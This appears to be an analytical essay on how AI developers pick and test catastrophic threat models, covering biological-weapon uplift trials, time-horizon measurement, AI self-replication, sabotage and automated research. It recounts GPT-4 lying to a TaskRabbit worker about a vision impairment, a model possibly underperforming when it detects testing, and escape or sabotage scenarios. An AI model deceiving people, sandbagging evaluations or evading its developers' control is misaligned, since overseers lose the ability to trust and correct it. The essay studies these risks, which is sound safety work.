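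Anthropic looks for harms that are both large and likely. Sometimes it makes a rough estimate of expected damage (the probability of each harm times its size, added up), and sometimes it reasons informally. This is a sensible way to compare risks, but the result can depend mostly on the least certain number. Suppose one threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000. The expected deaths are 10,000 and 100, so the rarer threat ranks far higher. But if its true probability is 1 in a million, its expected deaths fall to 10 and it ranks lower. An error that large is hard to rule out for an event that has never happened.

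The case for including sabotage is uncertain for an additional reason. Anthropic bases it on the other catastrophes on its list, rather than on a direct estimate of the deaths an AI's sabotage would cause. It reasons that sabotage could raise the probability of those catastrophes, perhaps by half, which would add about half of their expected harm. If Anthropic has overestimated that harm, it has overestimated the harm from sabotage as well. The figure of one half also assumes that the sabotage happens. If there is only a 10% chance of that, sabotage adds about a twentieth of the other catastrophes' expected harm.

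**A clear role for AI.** One of Anthropic's criteria for listing a threat is that AI adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. Sabotage by an AI model and automated research meet this criterion by definition. Whether biological weapons meet it is an empirical question, roughly the one uplift trials are designed to answer. Evaluators therefore need some view about uplift before they decide to measure it. This is fine as long as a threat can be removed from the list after repeated low results.

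The condition is harder to meet for harms with many causes. If public trust collapses over ten years, AI may have contributed a great deal without anyone being able to separate its share from those of politicians and social media companies. Such a harm could be worse than many on the list without meeting the condition.

OpenAI has a similar requirement, which it calls "net new". The outcome must have been impossible with the tools available in, for example, 2021. But OpenAI counts the scale, the attacker and the cost as part of the outcome. Criminals were stealing data long before 2021, but a novice stealing it from 10,000 companies for $100 would be new. Because the outcome can be described in so many ways, it is hard to think of a serious AI-assisted harm that couldn't qualify.

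Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is useful because writers can invent frightening scenarios much faster than terrorists can carry them out. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups that want to cause extreme harm often fail.

Applied strictly, though, the check would remove most of Anthropic's own list. No AI system has sabotaged a company in a way that led to a global catastrophe. Nobody has released a novel weapon of the kind Anthropic has in mind, with effects far beyond those of COVID-19, and the company itself calls that threat model "inherently uncertain". These threats stay on the list because of the exception for cases where AI changes the pattern. The exception is reasonable, since past attackers had no AI to help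 them, but it means the list depends mostly on a theory about AI and little on history. Someone could use the same exception to add election manipulation to the list.

Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others. It expects work on sabotage to give it early experience with problems that will come up again in more dangerous forms. That is a good reason for a company to work on a threat, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the threat is, so the list is not purely a ranking of dangers.

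Among the same additional factors, Anthropic favours prevention for threats that are hard to spot early and respond to in time. OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category only if evaluators can build tests that closely follow its potential for harm. If a danger gives little warning and evaluators can't devise a good test for it, Anthropic has a reason to move it up its list, while OpenAI has a reason to leave it off.

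### Measurability, law and national security

A sceptic might say that theories of catastrophe influenced the lists less than all this suggests, and that companies test what they can measure, what the law requires and what governments already worry about, then use the theory to justify their choices. A good deal of evidence supports this view.

OpenAI officially uses measurability as a criterion, most clearly for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it moved them from its tracked categories to its research categories, explaining that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Nuclear weapons would be near the top of the list if severity alone decided the matter. Measurability may not be the only reason for the move, because OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which make the harm less likely as well as harder to test. Political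 strategy may also have disappeared from the list because it is hard to measure. It was central to Bostrom's picture of how an AI would take power, but evaluators have no obvious equivalent of a capture-the-flag contest for it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested scores in forecasting competitions, which seem a distant proxy for gaining and using political influence.

The law has changed what companies publish. OpenAI doesn't track persuasion under its own framework, but it lists harmful manipulation in the one it wrote for regulators. Its view of the evidence doesn't seem to have changed much between the two. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. So a legal requirement can put a danger on the list without producing a serious test for it.

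The influence of national security is easiest to see in the phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", a category from military and emergency planning. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would be frightening and expensive but seems unlikely to kill tens of thousands of people. Its place on several lists suggests that their compilers adopted the government's whole category. Governments also have staff who understand these weapons and may lawfully discuss the secret parts, which makes cooperation on testing easier, whereas no ministry has decades of experience with AI systems that seek power.

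But the sceptic's account does not easily explain the last column of the table. Self-replication, deception and sabotage by an AI were not established concerns of defence ministries, and they are difficult to measure. Evaluators were testing for self-replication in 2023, before the EU Code or California's law existed. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category in 2025 because it saw a distinct and possibly irreversible danger in a rapid acceleration of AI progress, though it also mentioned having separate evaluations for self-improvement. Without the theory of misaligned power-seeking, it is hard to explain why anyone thought to test for these dangers.

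The Shanghai list is some further evidence against a purely legal explanation, since a Chinese laboratory has little reason to organise its work around California's statute. But it does not independently confirm that these are the right dangers, because the Western lists probably influenced it. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, METR, and Phuong and colleagues when they introduce the idea of frontier risks.

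The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Theories of catastrophe supplied most of the candidates, and practical considerations then strongly influenced which ones got a threshold, a well-funded test or only a paragraph. A danger may therefore be missing because experts judged it unlikely or because nobody knew how to test for it, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

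Companies also do little to find the dangers they have overlooked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and tended to keep to predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

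## Biological weapons: what tests of uplift assume

Biological weapons are on every list in the table above, largely because of concern that AI could give more people the ability to start a pandemic. Evaluators investigate this concern by measuring uplift. Their results range from the large gains in protocol writing described earlier to no significant gain in the laboratory. The trials tested different steps, so which result matters more depends on what stops would-be attackers now.

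### For whom, compared with what, and at which step

An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who used the model, what they would have used instead, and which step they attempted. A model might help a student write a protocol but not help a professional virologist, who could have written it anyway. The virologist might still benefit at a harder step that the student never reaches.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how developers word their thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to the models already on the market. Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs laboratory uplift studies, quotes a RAND-led paper that defines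 such studies as measuring performance "relative to a status quo". For most people, the status quo now includes AI. But researchers usually give the control group internet access with AI blocked, which is closer to OpenAI's fixed baseline than to what an attacker without the newest model would use.

The size of the reported uplift also depends on the unit. Some researchers report odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people succeed without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. If 60% succeed without AI, the same multiplication raises the rate to about 88%, which is only 1.5 times as high. Anthropic instead divides the average mark of the group with the model by that of the control group. In one of its trials the control group scored 25%, so even perfect marks for everyone with the model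 would have counted as only a fourfold uplift.

### Novices, expert teams and design tools

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, an individual or small group with modest resources uses AI to make a known weapon for mass murder. Anthropic thinks that a sufficiently capable model could bring novices up to the level of experts. It assumes that knowledge is an important bottleneck, so it set aside radiological and nuclear weapons, where getting the materials is a bigger obstacle. It gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, and the authorities might notice the early ones.

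In Anthropic's other threat model, a moderately resourced team, perhaps with expert backing, makes a novel weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The team's experts already know the textbook biology and can run a laboratory, so they would want help with design or unfamiliar problems, or might want to work faster. In February the company rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty.

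OpenAI has a similar division. Its Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without human help. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, for actors with low to medium resources, and no separate level for an expert team.

It is often unclear whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, found it hard to be confident about the threshold for known weapons. The company also acknowledged that, read literally, its threshold for novel weapons already applies to many models, since they give "significant help" to experts. A good search engine also gives experts significant help. The company rejected the literal reading because it doesn't match the danger the threshold is meant to capture.

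Specialised biological design tools suggest another threat model. These AI models are trained on biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, and propose new molecules or even whole genomes. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 1,196 AI models in biology, and the largest categories are protein engineering and small-molecule design. Anterola and colleagues draw on biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 distinction between chatbots, which mostly make existing information easier to get and use, and design tools, which affect what people can make. Evaluators who only ask a chatbot questions don't test what the design tools can do.

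### Which steps the tests cover

Anterola and colleagues split the path to a biological attack into six layers, K1 to K6. K6 is evading screening, surveillance and attribution. The table shows the other five layers and the tests the researchers match to each.

| Layer | Main barrier | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| K1: choosing an agent and planning | Information | Long written questions about biological threats; protocol questions |
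| K2: acquiring materials | Physical access and screening | Protocol questions; OpenAI's tests of AI agents that use biology tools |
| K3: enhancing the agent | Hands-on and expert knowledge | Virology troubleshooting; protocol questions; biological design tasks |
| K4: formulation | Hands-on and expert knowledge | One of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests, in part |
| K5: delivery | Physical and operational | No specific test |

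The novice threat model first led evaluators to test models with knowledge questions, because a novice by definition lacks knowledge. Leading models now do so well on many of these questions that the scores no longer distinguish them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

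In troubleshooting tests, which are harder, evaluators describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and ask for the cause. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on such questions in early 2025, even in the experts' own specialties. On AISI's own troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 44% (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). These tests are relevant if attackers get stuck because nobody can tell them what went wrong, but much less so if attackers can't carry out the advice.

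In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte did this with Claude Opus 4 over three days. They thought the model substantially increased the risk in parts of acquiring a bioweapon, but also found that it made critical errors that would stop many actors. Experts are good at spotting such errors, but they have to guess whether a novice would spot them.

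Evaluators need harder proxies when the threat model assumes an expert team. One is a design task in which a model has to relate biological sequences to their functions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on this task. The company treats this as an early sign of the ability to help with novel weapons, one that is necessary but not sufficient.

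Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of an attack by multiplying the chances of getting through each layer, given success at all the earlier ones. They argue that even a very large improvement in planning may add little to the overall chance while the physical layers remain very difficult. This is right in absolute terms, but because the chances are multiplied, doubling the chance at K1 doubles the overall chance however hard K5 is, as in the three-stage example earlier. The argument is therefore reassuring about marginal risk only if success at K1 is already close to certain, or if the people AI helps at K1 would fail at a later layer anyway.

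Anterola and colleagues also warn against treating every layer as a single obstacle. An attacker may have several ways to acquire materials or deliver a weapon, and needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so counting only one route would underestimate the danger by almost half.

### Trials of written work

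Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two from early 2024. In one, OpenAI gave tasks related to creating a biological threat to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, while others had only the internet. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25, which weakly suggests that novices are not the people who benefit most.

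RAND, an American research organisation, asked participants to plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. Those models are now about three years old, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

Anthropic later ran a trial with the models' safeguards removed. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and Deloitte marked the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. All the Opus 4 participants still made critical mistakes. The uplift was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its signal for stronger safeguards, but the company applied them anyway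 because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

Because of that decision, Anthropic now reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to decide whether weaker safeguards are enough. It assumes that its strongest models need the stronger safeguards, and it checks these models' abilities with automated tests. This is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it means that the February 2026 report has no trial figure for how much Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, would help a novice to plan.

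AISI ran the protocol-writing trial described earlier, in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Its staff also tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring. The laboratory check makes the trial a more convincing measure of protocol quality, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have followed them.

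In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer design and coding tasks, and each usually worked either with AI or without it, but not both. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

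On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat the experts. The comparison was uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the researchers wanted novices to have ample time. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a participant who copied out a model's answer might have scored higher. Novices could therefore gain more uplift by learning to use AI better, even if the models never improved. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

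### The wet-lab trial

The 153-participant trial mentioned earlier is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

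For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

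Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks, so one significant result is not very surprising.

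People with AI did get further, with higher completion rates than people without it on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the low end would mean that AI makes novices somewhat less successful.

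The researchers had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with AI to complete the sequence. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for AISI's written protocols, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did.

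Anterola and colleagues' layers help explain the difference. The large gains are in planning and written problem-solving, which belong to K1 and the more theoretical parts of K3. Participants in the laboratory trial also needed skills that they had to acquire by practice. But the trial doesn't match any single layer. In the OpenAI scheme that Anterola and colleagues adapted, the third stage was magnification, or producing more of the agent, and they replaced it with enhancement. A novice who wants to make a known agent may not need to enhance it, and magnification, which is central to the novice threat model, has no obvious layer of its own.

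### Reassurance, or a test of old models

Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring if hands-on skill is the bottleneck. Models that outperformed virologists on written questions made little measurable difference to what novices could produce in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a procedure is better than reading about it. Participants with AI also became less convinced over the course of the study that it was helping.

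The researchers also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. They supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. Someone who completed every task would still have been far from having a weapon, because the trial didn't cover formulation or delivery.

The first objection to this reassurance is the age of the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and at RAND analysed participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that included a decision participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have made this decision correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded in the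 laboratory, so the problem seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% that the earlier figures implied. The models contributed to the failures because they often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

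This is good evidence that hands-on skill wasn't the only bottleneck, but it doesn't show that skill was unimportant, because even if the 41% is right, most people with a workable plan still failed. The figure could also overstate how often everyone else would have succeeded with such a plan, since people who chose carefully at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. A new trial with current models would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one of comparable size.

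The other dispute is about how hard it is to acquire hands-on skill. Researchers often call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is difficult to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio argue that the term combines very different things. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, and they say American universities award well over 100,000 degrees in biology and related fields each year.

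The wet-lab trial partly supports this view. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it without AI or a teacher. However, only one in 17 participants across both groups completed the core sequence after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Even if each technique is easy to learn, a long chain of them may still be very difficult, because a mistake at any step can ruin the result.

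AISI reports some evidence on the other side. In its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not show that novices succeed more often with a model than without one. The second may arise because keen participants use the model more and also try harder at everything else. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between usage and success in their cell culture task.

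Anthropic acknowledges much of this uncertainty. It says test results are hard to translate into real-world danger because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it has to use proxies. These uncertainties concern assumptions about the threat model, and higher scores on the same tests won't resolve them.

Even a large laboratory effect would not translate directly into an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One way to get that answer is to assume that only a quarter of the existing risk comes from people whom AI would help as much as the novices in the trial.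 The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but they evidently did not treat novice uplift as a direct measure of the danger.

### The case for testing experts

Hong and colleagues may also have tested the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask better questions, notice when a model is wrong and carry out its advice, so they may become dangerous with AI well before a novice does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields where they lack knowledge.

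A little evidence comes from real use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of scientists, rather than novices asking for a recipe, using Claude for biological research that concerned Anthropic. The company made the cases public in September 2026. We can infer little from them about how many attackers would be scientists, because a company is more likely to notice some users than others, and legitimate research can look alarming.

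Testing only experts would also be a mistake, because there are far fewer of them and many could already do what the model would help with. Esvelt's argument depends on how many people could cause a pandemic, and AI could increase that number most by helping people who are just short of the necessary skill. These might be biology students or technicians, who fall between the novices in the wet-lab trial and the experts in a weapons team.

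The trials with experts mostly assess written protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that the uplift Anthropic measured rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's threshold of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model that detected it was being tested might also have given less help than it could.

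In a later trial with Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Anthropic did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The model clearly helped, but it is difficult to tell how much closer a better plan would bring an expert team to a working weapon. To find out, Anthropic would need to test the same people in a laboratory, and nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of that kind.

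Anterola and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet set a common biological threshold for developers. They would like one that is triggered when a simulation combining experts' estimates puts the increase in an attacker's chance of success above a preset level, such as a doubling. The improvement would have to be at K2, K4 and K5, where they think the bottlenecks are. The experts' estimates don't exist yet, and sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against real attacks.

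### AI-designed viruses

In 2026, King and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that is hard to fit into any of these tests. They used genomic language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, to generate thousands of possible genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to CSIS, they had nearly 300 of the genomes synthesised, and 16 produced viable viruses.

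Someone who worries mainly about novices has little reason to change their mind, because the work required expert researchers, specially adapted models, a way of filtering the candidates, and extensive laboratory screening. A person who couldn't complete the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial would have no use for a list of new genomes.

Someone who worries about expert teams should probably take the bacteriophage experiment more seriously, because AI produced working biological designs and not just advice. But bacteriophages don't infect people, and researchers can safely make and test hundreds of them. No responsible evaluator could run the same experiment with dangerous human viruses, so any estimate of how well the method would work on them must rest largely on theory. The experiment also had no control group of experts designing genomes by other means, so it demonstrates a capability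 but doesn't measure uplift.

An ordinary chatbot test would not have detected this capability either. Evaluators could have given experts a general-purpose model, marked their written plans and found no uplift, even though a specialised model made the design work much easier. CSIS suggests that such tools may matter most to a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider, who already has most of the other things an attacker would need.

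The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. SecureBio has built tests in which an AI agent operates specialised biology models for the user, and found that agents could use protein design tools effectively but did so inconsistently. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) describes a project in which two general-purpose Claude models produced 1,320 designs for proteins that attach to 15 biological targets, and outside laboratories confirmed that some of them worked. OpenAI has worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to evaluate how GPT-5 proposes and improves laboratory experiments.

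A developer who tests chatbots with novices and assumes that only experts use design tools could miss a user with moderate training who asks a general-purpose agent to run them. That person would still need materials and laboratory skill, but the agent could supply some of the design expertise they lack.

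## Autonomy: from self-replication to sabotage and automated research

In the biological threat models, a person wants to cause harm and an AI model helps. Most tests of autonomy come from threat models in which the AI is the actor, or does so much of the work that people lose control of the outcome. Developers use "autonomy" to refer to at least three dangers. A model could survive and copy itself outside its developer's control. It could automate AI research, making progress too fast for anyone to manage. Or it could undermine the work of an organisation while deployed there as a trusted assistant. A model may be close to posing one of these dangers and far from posing the others, so a rating of "low autonomy" is hard to interpret without knowing which danger the evaluators had in mind.

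### Copying itself

The first autonomy evaluations tested for self-replication. They were based on a threat model in which an AI copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers it has rented, so its developer can no longer switch it off.

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to self-replicate before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. They connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found that it could not replicate. In one well-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. A researcher had been helping the model, though many people took the episode as a sign that it was scheming. Later that year, ARC Evals published 12 tasks relevant to replication,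 including setting up a language model on a new server. Its agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, completed only the easiest tasks.

The self-proliferation tasks from Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind were similar. When an agent got stuck at a milestone, a human expert could help it continue, and the researchers estimated how much information the expert had to supply. This estimate shows roughly how far the agent was from succeeding, which a pass/fail result would not.

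A model that completed the whole chain without help would be alarming, but any lesser result is hard to interpret. A model that can rent servers and earn money still can't escape if it can't get its weights out of a guarded company, and the difficulty of that depends on the company's security as well as the model. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that replication would take more long-term agency than Claude Opus 4.6 had shown. It also thought that an escape would probably be detected and that the stakes were limited. OpenAI, as described earlier, considers the threat model too immature to track.

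### Time horizons

METR has since become best known for a more general measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the model's results. One way to write the curve is

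p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

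In March 2025 the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and the update, which adds far longer tasks, showed that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

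The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

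Even a reliable doubling of the time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

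Anyone who uses the horizon as a sign of danger also has to assume that METR's tasks resemble the dangerous ones. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that can be scored automatically. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer visually, horizons have been 40 to 100 times shorter. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers train their models on the kind of work METR tests. It also notes that at one point only 14 tasks covered the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's score.

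To fill the gap, METR also included tasks that need more judgement in its November update, Newsroom America reports. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the developers' own figures for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This discrepancy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer the speed of AI research directly from METR's chart. It matters less for judging whether a model could break into a server, because that task is closer to the ones METR uses.

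The success rate that matters also depends on the threat model. An escaped model with a thousand copies might need only one of them to succeed, so even a 1% chance per copy would be alarming. A researcher who can easily check an AI's work can tolerate failure half the time. A model that sabotages its own developer would need to be far more reliable than 50%, because one clumsy attempt could expose it. It would also have to avoid notice, which a time-horizon task doesn't test.

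### Automating AI research

The threat from automated research starts with a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report*: more capable models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable models. The loop may stall at the second stage because experiments also need computing power, which AI labour can't fully replace. If it doesn't stall, Anthropic sees two routes to catastrophe. People who control the AI could upset the balance of power within or between countries, or the AI systems could have dangerous goals of their own.

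In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was nowhere near able to fully automate the work. Most of its automated tests were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument in May. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR worried that such a conversation could push people towards lower estimates, though it saw no sign of strong pressure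 in this case. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no.

METR's more important criticism was about the threat model. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research well before that. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only decided what to investigate, research would not be fully automated. Yet progress could be many times faster, and the balance of power could shift as Anthropic feared. A test for full automation would give a reassuring result until very late.

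METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of public use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence is only available after release.

By July Anthropic had a threshold based on speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a model crosses it if capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. This threshold fits the feedback-loop scenario much better, and evaluators can measure it without deciding what counts as replacing a researcher.

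METR then spent months inside Anthropic measuring the speed of its progress. In November it estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

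Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress hides a much larger change in the research itself. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
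- Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the figure up again, to perhaps ten.

The result depends heavily on the assumption in the middle step. If labour mattered three times as much as computing power, tripling the output would take only about 4.3 times the labour. Under either assumption, AI could be adding several times the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers while people still set the direction. In May, METR said the company had overlooked a situation close to this one.

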